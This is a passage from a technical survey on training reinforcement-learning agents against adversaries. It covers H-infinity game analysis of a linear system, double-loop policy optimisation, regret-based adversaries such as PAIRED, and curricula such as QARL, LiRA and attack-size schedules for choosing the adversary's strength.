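This value is 37 at L = 0, 103 at L = 2 and 513 at L = 2.4. It goes to infinity as L approaches 2.47, where the state stops decaying. The adversary's learning algorithm follows the gradient toward that point and destabilizes the system. Zhang, Hu and Başar used a step size of only 10⁻¹⁰, so the instability did not come from too large a step.

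For K = −6.6, the norm is 1.37, just below γ. As the adversary approaches either edge of stability against this policy, the penalty for its pushes outweighs the damage they do, and its payoff falls to minus infinity. The adversary has a finite best reply between the two edges, L = −2.56, with a payoff of 54.1.

In this game, the inner problem is finite if the agent's policy is stable and its H-infinity norm is below γ. The gains from −8.22 to −3.78 are stable, but at γ = 1.44 only those from about −6.66 to −4.95 are robustly stabilizing. The LQR gain of −5.20 has a norm of 1.24, so it would have been a safe start at γ = 1.44 but not at γ = 1.2, which is still well above γ*.

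### A safe start that still fails

Zhang, Hu and Başar started from K = −6.6 and trained the adversary until it reached its best reply, L = −2.56. They then fixed the adversary's policy and trained the agent, and the system became unstable again.

The adversary's rule is now w = 2.56x. It suits an agent that overcorrects, since K = −6.6 turns a state of x into −0.27x, and the push increases the overshoot to −0.65x. Against this fixed rule, the agent faces a different system:

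x⁺ = 2.316x − 0.45u

The two players share one objective, so the charge on the adversary counts in the agent's favour. The charge is 13.6x² per step, which leaves the agent with a net cost of

(1 + K² − 13.6)x² = (K² − 12.6)x²

If K is between −3.55 and 0, this is negative. The agent then benefits from a large state, because the adversary, following its rule, pushes harder and incurs a larger penalty as the state grows. The total from x = 1 is 54.1 at K = −6.6, 4.6 at K = −4 and −54 at K = −3. It falls to minus infinity as K approaches −2.92. At that gain, the state would grow by 38 percent per step if the adversary stopped pushing.

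Removing the disturbance penalty from the agent's objective, as Lee and Lee do in their agent's update, would not be enough here. The agent's best reply to w = 2.56x would then be K ≈ −4.23, which is stable. But its norm is 3.2, so the adversary's next inner problem would have an infinite value. K = −4.23 is a good policy only while the adversary keeps using w = 2.56x, which was designed for a different policy. With or without the penalty, the agent relies on a rule that the adversary will abandon as soon as it is allowed to learn again.

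### The double-loop algorithm

The remedy that Zhang, Hu and Başar propose is to let the adversary find its best reply each time, but to let the agent take only one limited step before the adversary replies again. For one state and R = 1, the algorithm is:

1. Start from a robustly stabilizing gain K.
2. Hold K fixed and train the adversary from L = 0 until it reaches its best reply. Call the resulting payoff from x = 1 P.
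3. Compute F = γ²P/(γ² − C²P), which adds the effect of the worst disturbance to the cost still to come.
4. Replace K by K − 2η[(1 + B²F)K − ABF], where the step size η is at most 1/(2(1 + B²F)).
5. Return to step 2.

Step 4 uses a natural policy gradient, which rescales the ordinary gradient to remove the effect of the state's typical size in each direction. With the largest allowed step size, the new gain is ABF/(1 + B²F), the gain from an ordinary LQR step with F in place of P.

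At K = −6.6, P is 54.1 and F is 131, so the largest allowed η is 0.018. Taking the largest allowed step each time gives gains of −5.78, −5.52 and −5.50, all in the safe range. The last is the best gain to two decimals.

Zhang, Hu and Başar prove that a step within this limit always leads from one robustly stabilizing policy to another. If the step size is within the limit at the starting policy, the algorithm converges to the best policy, and its error after N rounds shrinks at least as fast as 1/N. The adversary's training within each round converges faster, at a geometric rate.

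This result needed a new argument because the cost does not prevent a step to a gain where the worst-case cost is infinite. In ordinary LQR, the cost rises to infinity at the edge of the stable gains, so an algorithm that always lowers the cost cannot cross that edge. In the game at γ = 1.44, the worst-case cost from x = 1 is 34.0 at the best gain, rises to only about 65 at K = −6.66, and is infinite immediately beyond that gain. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Derivative-Free Policy Optimization for Linear Risk-Sensitive and Robust Control Design*, warn that ordinary policy gradients can lose the attenuation level in this way even when the gradients are exact. They extend the double-loop method to games of fixed length in which both players learn from sampled trajectories. Sampling adds errors, so they have to prove that the agent keeps a minimum distance from the edge throughout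 training.

The adversary doesn't always need to finish its training. In Zhang, Hu and Başar's simulations, alternating single steps and simultaneous updates also worked when the initial policy was robustly stabilizing. Some other schedules with several adversary steps per round failed even with such an initial policy, and no theorem yet explains which schedules work.

### Finding a safe starting policy

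A policy that stabilizes the system but whose H-infinity norm is too high can become a safe starting point if its norm is brought below γ. Zhang, Hu and Başar lower the norm directly by computing it for gains slightly above and below the current one, estimating the slope, and taking a small step downhill. From K = −4.6, with their step size, it takes about 55 steps to reach the safe range at −4.95. From there, even alternating single steps by the two players led quickly to the best policy.

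If the model is known, the Hamiltonian eigenvalue method gives the norm. Otherwise, the norm has to be estimated from experiments on the system. One could also start at γ = 2, where K = −4.6 is already safe, and lower γ as the agent improves.

One of the NeurIPS reviewers asked why anyone who knows the system's matrices would not use classical robust control instead. For a system this small, there is no reason not to use it, since a Riccati equation gives the best gain immediately. The example is useful because the right answer is known, so any failure must come from the training method. Other reviewers pointed out that the theory covers only linear systems whose state the agent observes in full, and that the guaranteed rate of convergence is slow. No comparable guarantee exists for a neural network that controls a walking robot.

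With a force limit f, the adversary's payoff against K = −4.6 stays finite in an episode of fixed length, but its net gain can reach 1.57f² per step. An experimenter would see the adversary push at the limit all the time.

### When success is too rare

An agent can also fail when the task is possible and the inner problem is finite. Suppose an episode earns a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the agent learns from batches of 100 episodes. If it succeeds in one episode out of ten, nearly every batch contains successes to learn from. If it succeeds in one out of a thousand, about 90 percent of the batches contain none, and the policy gradient estimated from those batches is zero.

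A robot usually earns some reward at every step, which gives the agent more to compare. But if the robot always falls within half a second, the agent learns only about that half second.

The collapse in Long and colleagues' preliminary experiment on legged robots most likely happened because an untrained robot could not stay up long enough to learn. Raising the random forces gradually to the same 100 newtons prevented the collapse, so the task was possible at full strength. The forces were also random, not optimized by an adversary, so there was no inner optimization problem whose value could have been infinite.

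*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) reports a similar need when the adversary distorts what the agent observes. Its implementation gradually increases the size of the distortions while collecting the agent's experience, but trains the adversary at full strength throughout. The paper describes this schedule as important for the agent's convergence.

In Lee and Lee's experiments with a double pendulum, two links balanced on a moving cart, results varied widely under the same force limit. Their adversary and RARL's could both push the upper link with a force of up to 5. After training, Lee and Lee replaced the adversary with a constant push of 4. Agents trained with their ratio objective fell in 8 percent of episodes, while agents trained by RARL and the other methods in the main comparison fell in 54 to 100 percent. So RARL's poor result was not because the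 push was too strong for any agent to learn to withstand.

On a single pendulum, where a fall did not end the episode, RARL did at least as well as Lee and Lee's method. RARL's average cost was 0.59 without a push and 28.5 under a push of 6, compared with 1.91 and 34.1 for Lee and Lee's method. An unregulated adversary seems to do the most harm where a fall ends the episode, which fits the explanation that the agent lacks useful experience. However, the comparison doesn't isolate that cause. RARL updated its two players in alternating blocks of ten episodes, whereas Lee and Lee's method updated both at every step, and the double pendulum is also harder to balance.

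### Mazes that no agent can solve

Dennis and colleagues give a clear example of an adversary that leaves its agent nothing to learn from. Their adversary builds a maze by choosing the agent's starting point and the goal, then adding walls one block at a time. The agent sees only the nearby part of the maze and earns a reward for reaching the goal.

An ordinary adversary's reward is the negative of the agent's. In a maze, the easiest way to maximize it is to wall off the goal, which makes the maze impossible to solve. The agent then learns nothing that would help it in a solvable maze. Using a population of these adversaries didn't help, and the longest routes the agents learned to solve were about as long as with randomly placed walls.

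The objective is also flawed. If the adversary can build one unsolvable maze, every policy has a worst-case reward of zero, so the worst case doesn't distinguish a skilled agent from a useless one. Similarly, every controller has infinite cost in the game when γ is below γ*.

Their remedy, called PAIRED, adds a second agent, the antagonist, which attempts the same mazes. The adversary's reward is the regret,

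regret = antagonist's reward − agent's reward

In an unsolvable maze the agent and the antagonist both get zero, so the adversary gains nothing by building one. It gets a high reward only for mazes that the antagonist can solve and the agent can't. If faster solutions also get more reward, the adversary does best by building the easiest maze that the agent still fails. As the agent improves, the adversary has to build harder mazes.

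Dennis and colleagues prove that, under some conditions, a policy that minimizes the largest possible regret succeeds wherever success is possible. Suppose that the reward is 0 for failing a maze and between 0.6 and 1 for solving it. A policy that solves every solvable maze has a regret of at most 0.4, while a policy that fails a solvable maze has a regret of at least 0.6 on that maze. Minimizing the largest regret therefore selects a policy that solves them all. The theorem requires that such a policy exists and that the rewards for success and failure are far enough apart. It doesn't guarantee that training will find the policy.

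The trained agents then attempted mazes that people had designed. Each result comes from 50 trials, ten for each of five training runs:

| Training method | Solved in "Labyrinth" | Solved in "Maze" |
|---|---|---|
| Random walls | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary adversary | 10% | 0% |
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |

PAIRED also kept the Hopper task solvable. The agent kept earning rewards after the adversary reached full strength, and it performed better when mass and friction changed than the agent whose reward had dropped to zero. In that experiment, the regret objective served in place of a force limit, because an adversary gains nothing from forces that defeat both agents equally.

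### Solvable but out of reach

A task that the antagonist can solve may still be too hard for the agent to learn. Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, found this in a car-racing task in which PAIRED's adversary draws the track. The agent did badly on the first tracks and never recovered, although the antagonist learned to drive on the same tracks with the same algorithm.

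The adversary could then get high regret from very simple tracks, so it had no incentive to make them harder. Their complexity fell sharply after 2 million training steps, and after 5 million the agent still could not complete simple round tracks, which were clearly possible to complete. The agent seems to have learned poor behavior early and then succeeded too rarely to correct it.

As a remedy, Mediratta and colleagues let the agent copy the antagonist while still learning from its own rewards. Copying gives the agent examples of success that its own attempts do not produce. With this and other changes, PAIRED matched or exceeded the best competing methods in several environments.

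*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) also separates impossible tasks from those merely too hard to learn, and argues that no single limit on the adversary's strength suits a whole task. For example, a robot whose goal lies across a narrow bridge can recover from a large disturbance on open ground, but the same disturbance makes it fall on the bridge. If there is a safe detour, the robot learns to take it by training against a strong adversary. If the bridge is the only way, the adversary has to be weaker there or the task becomes impossible.

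Their adversary therefore adjusts its strength to the state. At each step, an agent that has adapted to the attack should still be able to achieve the worst-case return plus a chosen share of the gap between that and the undisturbed return. With a worst-case return of 2,000, an undisturbed return of 10,000 and a share of 0.6, the agent must be able to achieve 6,800. The best possible returns for a robot are unknown, so a learned critic estimates them using a slightly older copy of the agent.

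Schott and colleagues tested this on HalfCheetah, with an adversary that distorts the robot's observations. Shares between 0.3 and 0.7 worked well, and 0.6 worked best. Agents trained at one fixed strength did well near that strength but not at much higher or lower ones. Agents trained at random strengths were robust over a wider range, but the agent trained with a share of 0.6 did better still, both with and without disturbances.

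The experiment started with an agent that could already run, so it doesn't show whether the method would help one that had never learned to run. It used only three training runs per setting and did not include forces on the robot, which Schott and colleagues leave for later work.

### Telling the failures apart

The best evidence that a task is possible is a policy that succeeds against the adversary at full strength. The policy can come from any source, such as control theory, training with a weaker adversary, or a second agent. Beating one fixed adversary is not enough, because another adversary with the same limit may still defeat the policy.

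Showing that a task is impossible is harder than showing that it is possible, because failing to find a policy that works doesn't prove that none exists. The proof requires an argument about the system itself, such as the threshold U/a. In a maze, a simple search shows whether a path exists.

An experimenter can check for an infinite inner problem by freezing the agent's policy and training the adversary under several force limits. This test works only if the adversary's objective penalizes effort, because otherwise the adversary may push at the limit anyway. Against K = −4.6, doubling the limit quadruples the adversary's net payoff. Against K = −6.6, an adversary that starts with the system at rest does best by doing nothing, whatever its limit. A robot's cost stops rising once the robot has fallen, so there the sign of an infinite inner problem is that the adversary always pushes at the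 limit, even after the experimenter raises it.

If a good policy exists and the adversary's payoff levels off, the next thing to examine is the agent's own experience:

| Test | Impossible task | Infinite inner problem | Success too rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try policies from other sources at full strength | all fail | some succeed | some succeed |
| Freeze the agent's policy and raise the force limit of an adversary that pays for effort | no clear pattern | net payoff keeps growing | net payoff levels off |
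| Count successes in the training batches | none | often many at first | almost none |
| Restart from a policy that already succeeds at full strength | no such policy exists | helps if it is robustly stabilizing | helps |
| Likely remedy | a lower limit or a stronger motor | a safer start, smaller agent steps or a higher penalty weight | a weaker adversary at first, or a policy to copy |

One failure can also lead to another. An adversary with a force limit soon learns to push with the maximum allowed force against a policy such as K = −4.6, and a robot may then fall in every episode. The experimenter sees an agent that never succeeds, although the problem began with the starting policy. Zhai and colleagues' dissipation constraint, which penalizes pushes that destabilize the system, may stop this sequence early.

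A comparison by Donti, Roderick and colleagues (2020), in *Enforcing Robust Control Guarantees Within Neural Network Policies*, shows how far such tests can narrow down the cause of a failure. They trained RARL on five simulated systems and then searched for the worst disturbance within known bounds. On two randomly generated systems, the RARL agent became unstable. The task was possible, because a linear controller from robust control theory stayed stable on both. Success was also not too rare for the agent to learn from, at least by the end of training, because under ordinary disturbances RARL's cost on one of the systems was 27, compared with 253 for the linear controller.

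The two remaining explanations are an unsafe sequence of updates and an adversary in training that never found the worst disturbances. RARL often became unstable during training, which suggests that the updates were the cause, but Donti and colleagues did not test the two explanations separately. On a cart-pole and a simulated quadrotor, RARL stayed stable and did about as well in the worst case as the linear controller.

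When an adversary at full strength prevents the agent from learning, training against a weaker one may still prepare the agent for stronger attacks. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) tested this on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards. The attacker falsifies some of the rewards the agent observes. An agent trained against an attacker with a budget of 1 was also robust against attackers with budgets of 3 and 5. Unlike a physical force, a false reward cannot make a robot fall, so the result may not carry over to adversaries that apply forces.

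## Changing the adversary's strength during training

In the linear system from the last section, the starting gain K = −4.6 is unsafe at γ = 1.44 but safe once γ exceeds 1.91. Training can therefore start against a weaker adversary, say at γ = 2, where the best gain is −5.35. That gain has an H-infinity norm of 1.15, so it is a safe start for any γ above 1.15. The next stage can begin from it at γ = 1.16, and so on:

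| γ in this stage | Best gain K | Norm of that gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | −5.35 | 1.15 |
| 1.16 | −5.67 | 1.01 |
| 1.02 | −5.82 | 0.96 |
| 0.97 | −5.90 | 0.94 |

Each stage starts from the previous stage's policy, and that policy's norm determines how far γ can be lowered. The steps shrink as γ approaches γ* = 0.912. No controller has a norm below γ*, so this schedule never lowers γ to an unachievable level.

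When a neural network controls a robot, researchers have no easily computed norm for choosing the size of the next step. They therefore fix a schedule in advance or choose each step based on the agent's results. Machine learning researchers call either kind of schedule a curriculum.

### Schedules fixed in advance

The simplest schedule has two stages. The humanoid in *ADAPT* first trains for 15,000 rounds to walk without disturbances. It then trains from that policy for 20,000 more rounds while the external forces on its torso and limbs grow. No adversary chooses these forces. The baseline policy had the same training, so the experiments do not show how much the staging helped.

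Sheng and colleagues (2022) used a linear schedule for a real adversary in Curriculum Adversarial Training (CAT). Reddi, Tölle and colleagues ran CAT over 200 rounds in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023). The force limit was zero for the first 40 rounds, rose linearly until round 160, and then stayed at its full value. Such a schedule does not depend on how well the agent is doing, so the forces keep rising even if the agent collapses at round 80.

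### An adversary that starts out partly random

Reddi and colleagues propose a different way to weaken the adversary. In their method, Quantal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (QARL), the adversary may use its full force from the start but chooses its pushes partly at random. The probability of a push w in state s is proportional to

exp(−Q(s, w)/τ)

where Q(s, w) is the total reward the agent can expect after that push, and τ is a parameter called the temperature. At a very high temperature all pushes are about equally likely. As τ approaches zero, the adversary always picks the most harmful push, as in RARL. In between, if one push costs the agent 1 more than another, the adversary is 2.7 times as likely to choose it at τ = 1 and about 22,000 times as likely at τ = 0.1.

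Economists use the same formula to model people who choose better options more often but not always. They call the outcome between two such players a quantal response equilibrium. QARL approximates it with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard learning method that already rewards randomness in proportion to a temperature.

In each round, QARL draws several temperatures from a probability distribution p, trains the adversary at those temperatures, and then trains the agent. Afterwards it moves p towards a target distribution close to zero:

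minimize D(p, p_target), subject to E[J] ≥ ξ and D(p, p_old) ≤ ε

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another, and J is the agent's total reward at the sampled temperatures. The first constraint keeps the expected reward above a floor ξ. The second limits how far p can move in one update. In the experiments, the mean temperature starts at 0.05, the target mean is 0.001 and ε is 0.5. With these values, the first update can lower the mean only to about 0.043.

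For Hopper, the lower bound on the reward is only 5 over an episode of 500 steps, and Reddi and colleagues regard any policy that scores below that as catastrophically poor. The bound therefore takes effect only when performance collapses, not when a good policy gets somewhat worse. In the Hopper run they plot, the temperature fell while the reward was above 5 and held steady or rose again while it was below.

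The theory starts from a completely random adversary, but an adversary with a temperature of 0.05 may be far from random. If one push reduces the agent's total reward by 0.1 more than another, the adversary is 7.4 times as likely to choose it. The early adversary's randomness therefore depends on how much a single push changes the agent's total reward.

### QARL against a rising force limit

For comparison, Reddi and colleagues built a force curriculum that uses the same updating rule and the same floor, but applies them to the force limit instead of the temperature. The limit starts near zero and rises as long as the agent copes. They trained ten agents per method on each of 15 simulated tasks and measured the change relative to SAC without an adversary:

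| Method | What changes during training | Performance | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| QARL | temperature, paced by the agent's reward | +4.2% | +48.7% |
| RARL | nothing | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| Force curriculum | force limit, paced by the agent's reward | −14.7% | −3.3% |
| CAT | force limit, on a fixed schedule | −18.0% | +11.7% |

Performance here appears to mean the reward against a new adversary trained against the finished agent. Robustness is the reward without an adversary when properties such as mass and friction change.

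Surprisingly, the force curriculum did worse than plain RARL on both measures, so starting with a weak adversary was evidently not enough. QARL uses the same pacing rule, so its advantage probably comes from the randomness. The result for CAT is harder to interpret because CAT differs in more than its schedule. Its adversary is a gradient search rather than a trained network, and it acts through the agent's own joints.

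In a separate test, a four-legged robot had to cross a maze while the adversary blew wind at it. RARL's agent learned a poor policy. QARL's agent learned to anchor one leg on the ground and move with the others, and it still reached the goal in winds four times as strong as in training. The force curriculum did better here than the remaining methods, because its agents also reached the goal sometimes.

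QARL still needs a force limit. Reddi and colleagues chose one for each task, from 0.0005 for a two-link pendulum to 600 for the maze, because larger forces on the sensitive tasks made the agent collapse completely.

They also varied ε, the limit on each update. With a small ε, the adversary was still too random when training ended. With a large ε, the adversary's behaviour changed too abruptly for the agent to adapt, so the agent's reward fell and the curriculum stopped advancing. This is the same problem as lowering γ below the norm of the current gain, except that here the largest safe step can only be found by trial and error.

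### How randomness differs from a smaller force

In the tank, suppose that the adversary must add or remove exactly one unit of water. If the water would otherwise land at y, the cost becomes (y + 1)² or (y − 1)², a difference of 4y. An adversary that follows QARL's formula then makes an average push of

tanh(2y/τ)

At τ = 8 and y = 2, the adversary pushes in the harmful direction 73 percent of the time, and its average push is 0.46. At y = 0.1 the choice of direction hardly matters, so it picks the harmful one only 51 percent of the time, and its average push is 0.025. An adversary with a force limit of 0.46 has the same average push at y = 2, but its push is still 0.46 at y = 0.1.

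A temperature therefore weakens the adversary most where its choice of push has little effect on the outcome. Close to the target, the average push is about 2y/τ, proportional to y like the disturbance player's push in the H-infinity game, but each individual push is still full-sized.

The two kinds of weak adversary give the agent different experience. A random adversary exposes it to large forces from the start, but these tend to cancel out, so the agent rarely meets the long, steady push that is the tank's worst case. An adversary with a small force limit can plan to push steadily, but too weakly to do much harm. Nie and colleagues found that planned attacks did far more damage than random ones of the same size, so the direction of an attack matters a great deal.

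Making the adversary random does not help if even a random full-size push knocks the robot over, as seems to have happened in Long and colleagues' preliminary experiment. Such a robot needs a lower force limit first, and then the adversary's temperature could be lowered gradually.

### Several runs at each strength

The results of training against an adversary vary from run to run, and a bad policy from one stage becomes the starting point for the next. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum* (Wu and Vorobeychik, 2022) addresses this by training several times at each strength and keeping the best policy. The agents play Atari games, and the adversary changes the brightness of each pixel by up to a set number of levels out of 255.

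The method trains against a list of attack strengths that increase one level at a time. At each strength, it runs training up to K times, each time starting from the best policy so far. It scores each resulting policy by adding its reward without an attack to its average reward under attacks of the current and previous strengths. Wu and Vorobeychik found that including the reward without an attack was crucial, because policies that play well without attacks stay more stable in later stages. The method can skip any strengths that the current policy already withstands.

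In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, the resulting agents won every point under attacks of 20 levels. A naive curriculum, with one run per strength and no skipping, scored −21 under the same attacks, and an earlier robust method scored −17.7 at only 5 levels. In the game BankHeist at 15 levels, the naive curriculum scored zero, the skipping method scored 587, and a version that combined two kinds of training scored 962.

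The starting point is a better explanation for part of the gap than extra computation. The naive curriculum began from an ordinary agent, while the other versions began from one that could already withstand attacks of 3 levels. Three runs at each of 22 strengths make 66 runs, but the skipping version needed only about 19 in Pong, fewer than the naive curriculum's 25, and still scored 20.9 at 20 levels.

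Repeated runs aren't always necessary. With PPO, on two other games, Wu and Vorobeychik found training stable enough that one run per strength sufficed.

### A curriculum for drones

In *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments*, Panda, Perrusquía and Guo (2025) also attack the agent's observations. Their simulated drone has to reach a target while avoiding moving obstacles. They start with a policy trained with Tessler and colleagues' mixing method at α = 0.1, then raise the attack size from 2.0 to 5.0 in steps of 0.25.

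Each stage passes both its policy and its critic to the next. A critic's temporal-difference error is the gap between its estimate of the future reward and a better estimate made one step later. At each new attack size, training keeps the distribution of these errors close to the previous stage's, so that the agent doesn't forget what it has learned.

Panda and colleagues tested the drone with false satellite-navigation signals, which the training had not included. When its reported position was off by a constant amount, the drone reached the target within 500 steps in 99 to 100 percent of flights, compared with 20 to 24 percent for the best of the other robust methods. These figures do not measure collisions. An agent without robust training also beat several of the robust ones, which suggests that robustness to one kind of attack can transfer poorly to another.

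They chose to deploy the policy from attack size 4.0 rather than the final one from 5.0. The last stage of a curriculum doesn't necessarily produce the best policy, so the earlier ones are worth saving. The comparison with other methods does not show how much the gradual increase in attack size contributed on its own, because those methods lacked both the gradual increase and the matching of critic errors.

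### Paying the adversary to keep the task solvable

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, set no schedule at all. They change what the adversary wants, so that its difficulty follows the agent's skill. The adversary maximizes

−α × (agent's reward) + (1 − α) × (best possible reward)

where a second agent, called the oracle, estimates the best possible reward by training under the same disturbance. At α = 1 this is RARL's adversary. At α = 0.5 it is half the regret that Dennis and colleagues' PAIRED method uses.

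A simple case shows why α = 0.5 is a natural boundary. Suppose success earns 1 and failure 0. If the adversary makes the task impossible, the agent and the oracle both earn 0, and so does the adversary. If it sets a task that the oracle always solves and the agent solves with probability q, it earns 1 − α − αq, which is positive when q is below (1 − α)/α. At α = 0.5 that limit is 1, so the adversary never gains by making the task impossible. At α = 0.6 the limit is about 0.67, and if the agent succeeds more often than that, the adversary earns more by making the task impossible.

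In Huang and colleagues' experiment on a simulated lunar lander, the adversary delayed the agent's commands by up to ten steps. The agents were robust at α = 0.4 and 0.5, not robust at 0, and too cautious at 0.6 and 1. An automatic rule for setting α did about as well as the best fixed values.

In another experiment, a car had to merge onto a highway while the adversary controlled how aggressively another car drove. An adversary like RARL's learned to block the lane within about 20 rounds, and the agent's reward stayed at its minimum for the rest of training. With α = 0.5 the task stayed solvable, and the agent learned to enter the middle lane and then immediately move to the far one.

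The word "Stackelberg" refers to games in which one player commits first and the other responds. When the agent updates its policy, it takes into account how the adversary's best reply will change:

total gradient = direct effect + (change in the adversary's reply) × (effect of that reply on the agent)

In the linear game, an agent that trains against a fixed adversary may learn to rely on a rule that the adversary will soon stop using. The second term is meant to prevent this. In a zero-sum game, the term vanishes once the adversary has reached its best reply, because a small change in that reply has no first-order effect on the payoff. The term matters while the adversary is still learning, or when α is below 1. On the lunar lander with α = 0.5, it made training more stable than ordinary alternating updates did. However, it requires second derivatives, and the computation for these grows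 with the square of the number of policy parameters.

### A limit on lost prediction accuracy

Some robots learn a model that predicts the next state and reward, and use it to plan their actions. *LiRA* (Kobayashi, 2024) trains an adversary against such a model. The adversary uses disturbances to try to worsen the model's predictions, and a limit on the lost accuracy controls how strong the adversary may become.

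The method compares two versions of the model, of which only one receives the disturbance d as an input. On average the version that does not know d predicts worse, and LiRA requires

−ln p(s′, r | s, a) ≤ −ln p(s′, r | s, a, d) + ρ

where s′ is the next state and r the reward. Kobayashi set ρ to 1.5, which allows the uninformed version to give the actual outcome a probability density up to 4.5 times lower than the informed one does.

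A Lagrange multiplier λ between 0 and 1 enforces the limit. When the gap between the two versions exceeds ρ, λ rises, the adversary gains less from spoiling predictions, and another term in its objective pulls it back towards weak random noise. When the gap is below ρ, λ falls and the adversary grows stronger. The multiplier for an energy budget in the control game works similarly, rising until the disturbance fits the budget. But LiRA's limit applies to prediction errors, so it does not bound how much reward the robot loses.

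Kobayashi tested LiRA on a simulated worm with four joints that the robot controlled and two to four that the adversary could move. λ settled at an average of 0.47 with two disturbed joints, 0.63 with three and 0.69 with four, so the adversary was restrained more when it could do more damage. The values varied widely between training runs, with a spread of about 0.28. The tests used slowly drifting noise because independent noise mostly cancelled out, even when it was larger. LiRA had the best combined score for weak and strong noise in all three settings, although with four disturbed joints its lead over a fully adversarial method was small compared with the uncertainty.

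### LiRA on a real robot

A four-legged robot then learned with LiRA entirely in the real world. During training, the adversary sent virtual horizontal forces to the robot's controller, which moved the body as if they were real. The virtual forces could topple the robot, and an excessive one had tipped it over and damaged its frame during debugging.

Training consisted of 160 episodes of 30 seconds each, or 80 minutes by the robot's internal clock. Collecting the data took just under two hours of real time, and the whole experiment took over six hours, including computation and pauses to cool the motors. In the first half of training, the adversary's forces stayed close to weak noise. In the second half they grew, though not steadily, because λ depended on the state and rose again when the robot reached an unfamiliar state.

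After 40 minutes, the robot could withstand forces of about 30 newtons but lost its balance at 150 newtons, roughly its own weight. After 80 minutes, it stepped in the direction of the large force and stayed upright, and it did the same when a person pulled its body. Its total reward under the large force rose only from 682 to 703, so the change in behaviour is clearer than the change in score. Kobayashi did not run a fully adversarial method on the robot for comparison because the risk of damage was too high.

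When Kobayashi extended training to 120 minutes, the adversary became more aggressive and the robot fell more often. This should have raised λ quickly, but λ rose too slowly to restrain the adversary, probably because the stored data now consisted mostly of ordinary steps and the few bad ones had little influence. A controller that adjusts the adversary's strength automatically can therefore fail when training goes on too long, so someone still has to watch the robot.

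### Why these schedules are not bisection

All of these methods look for a suitable strength, but none of them finds a threshold as bisection does for γ*:

| Method | What sets the strength | Can it fall again? |
|---|---|---|
| CAT | number of rounds | no |
| QARL | agent's reward against a floor | yes |
| Wu and Vorobeychik | rewards of the trained policies | no |
| Panda and colleagues | fixed list of attack sizes | no |
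| Huang and colleagues | adversary's own objective | yes |
| LiRA | lost prediction accuracy | yes |

A policy that withstands every allowed push up to 50 newtons also withstands every allowed push up to 40, so for a given definition of success there is a single force limit above which the task can't be solved. To find that limit by bisection, we also need to test whether the task is solvable at a given force. The Riccati conditions provide this test for γ. A failed training run is less conclusive, because the task may be impossible or the optimizer may have got stuck.

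The linear system shows how this misleads bisection even without randomness. If every run starts from K = −4.6, all levels below 1.91 fail, and the search ends at 1.91, about twice γ*. Starting each run from the best policy so far reduces the error but doesn't remove it. After a success at γ = 2, bisection tries γ = 1, the midpoint between 0 and 2. This level is attainable, but the best gain at γ = 2 has a norm of 1.15, so it is an unsafe start for a run at γ = 1. The run fails, bisection discards all levels below 1, and the search ends at 1.00 instead of 0.91. The small steps in the table at the start of this section avoid the error.

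Randomness adds to the problem. If a run at a solvable strength succeeds 30 percent of the time, there is a 34 percent chance that three runs all fail. It takes 13 runs to bring that chance below 1 percent. The success rate probably drops further as the strength approaches the limit.

An agent can also seem robust when it is not. Some of Wu and Vorobeychik's agents had gradients close to zero almost everywhere, so attacks that followed the gradient had little effect. Wu and Vorobeychik therefore used four kinds of attack and counted the lowest reward.

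### Searching for the largest solvable strength

A search that allowed for these errors could go as follows:

1. Define success in advance, for example as falling in fewer than 5 percent of episodes.
2. Train at a strength slightly above the highest one passed so far, starting from the policy that passed.
3. Freeze the result and train several new adversaries against it from different starting points. Count a pass only if the policy withstands all of them.
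4. After a failure, repeat the run, then try a smaller step or a policy from another source.
5. Stop when repeated small steps fail, and keep the last policy that passed.

This gives a strength that the agent can probably handle, but an upper limit needs a separate argument. For a robot that has to keep a set speed on flat ground, friction gives an upper limit. Averaged over time, the ground cannot push back horizontally with more than the friction coefficient times the robot's weight. For a 35-kilogram robot and a coefficient of 0.6, that is 206 newtons, and no policy can hold the robot's speed against a stronger steady push. If training succeeds up to 80 newtons, the true limit is between 80 and 206 newtons.

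Wu and Vorobeychik come closest to such a search. They suggest setting a very high target and stopping when performance drops sharply. One version of their method stops when, at two consecutive strengths, no run keeps the attack-free reward high enough. This finds the largest attack their method can handle, which may be well below the largest that any method could. More recent work has had other aims. Panda and colleagues fix their largest attack size before training, as *ADAPT* does with its 40-newton forces. Schott and colleagues (2026) adjust the adversary from state to state and do not look for one limit for the whole task.

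## Choosing how much strength to prepare for

An agent does not have to train against the strongest adversary it could withstand. In the tank, the controller for γ* = √2 has a 24 percent higher cost than LQR under ordinary noise, which is worthwhile only if the extra protection matters. Whether it matters cannot be determined from γ*, which depends only on the system and the cost weights, not on how wrong the model is or how much rain to expect. A designer can choose a level above γ* using an estimate of the model's error, the amount of data used to build the model, the loss in ordinary performance, or tests on altered systems.

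### An estimate of the model's error

The small gain theorem turns an estimate of model error into a value of γ. Suppose the real tank follows

x⁺ = (1 + a)x + (1 + b)u

while the designer's model assumes that a and b are zero. The difference, ax + bu, acts like a disturbance w that the tank itself generates. Its size is at most √(a² + b²) times the size of the output z, which stacks x and u. The closed loop in turn amplifies w by at most its H-infinity norm. If the product of these two gains is below one, every signal comes back smaller each time it goes round the loop, so it dies out. A controller with a norm below γ is therefore safe for any error gain up to 1/γ.

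For example, suppose a deviation can grow or shrink on its own by up to 48 percent per step, and the pump can deliver up to 36 percent more or less than its setting. The error gain is then at most √(0.48² + 0.36²) = 0.6, so the norm must be below 1/0.6 = 1.67. LQR has a norm of 1.90, and it fails in the worst combination, where the tank follows x⁺ = 1.48x + 0.64u. With LQR's u = −0.618x, the deviation grows by 8 percent per step. The game at γ = 1.67 gives K = 0.846, which makes the deviation shrink by 6 percent per step in the same case.

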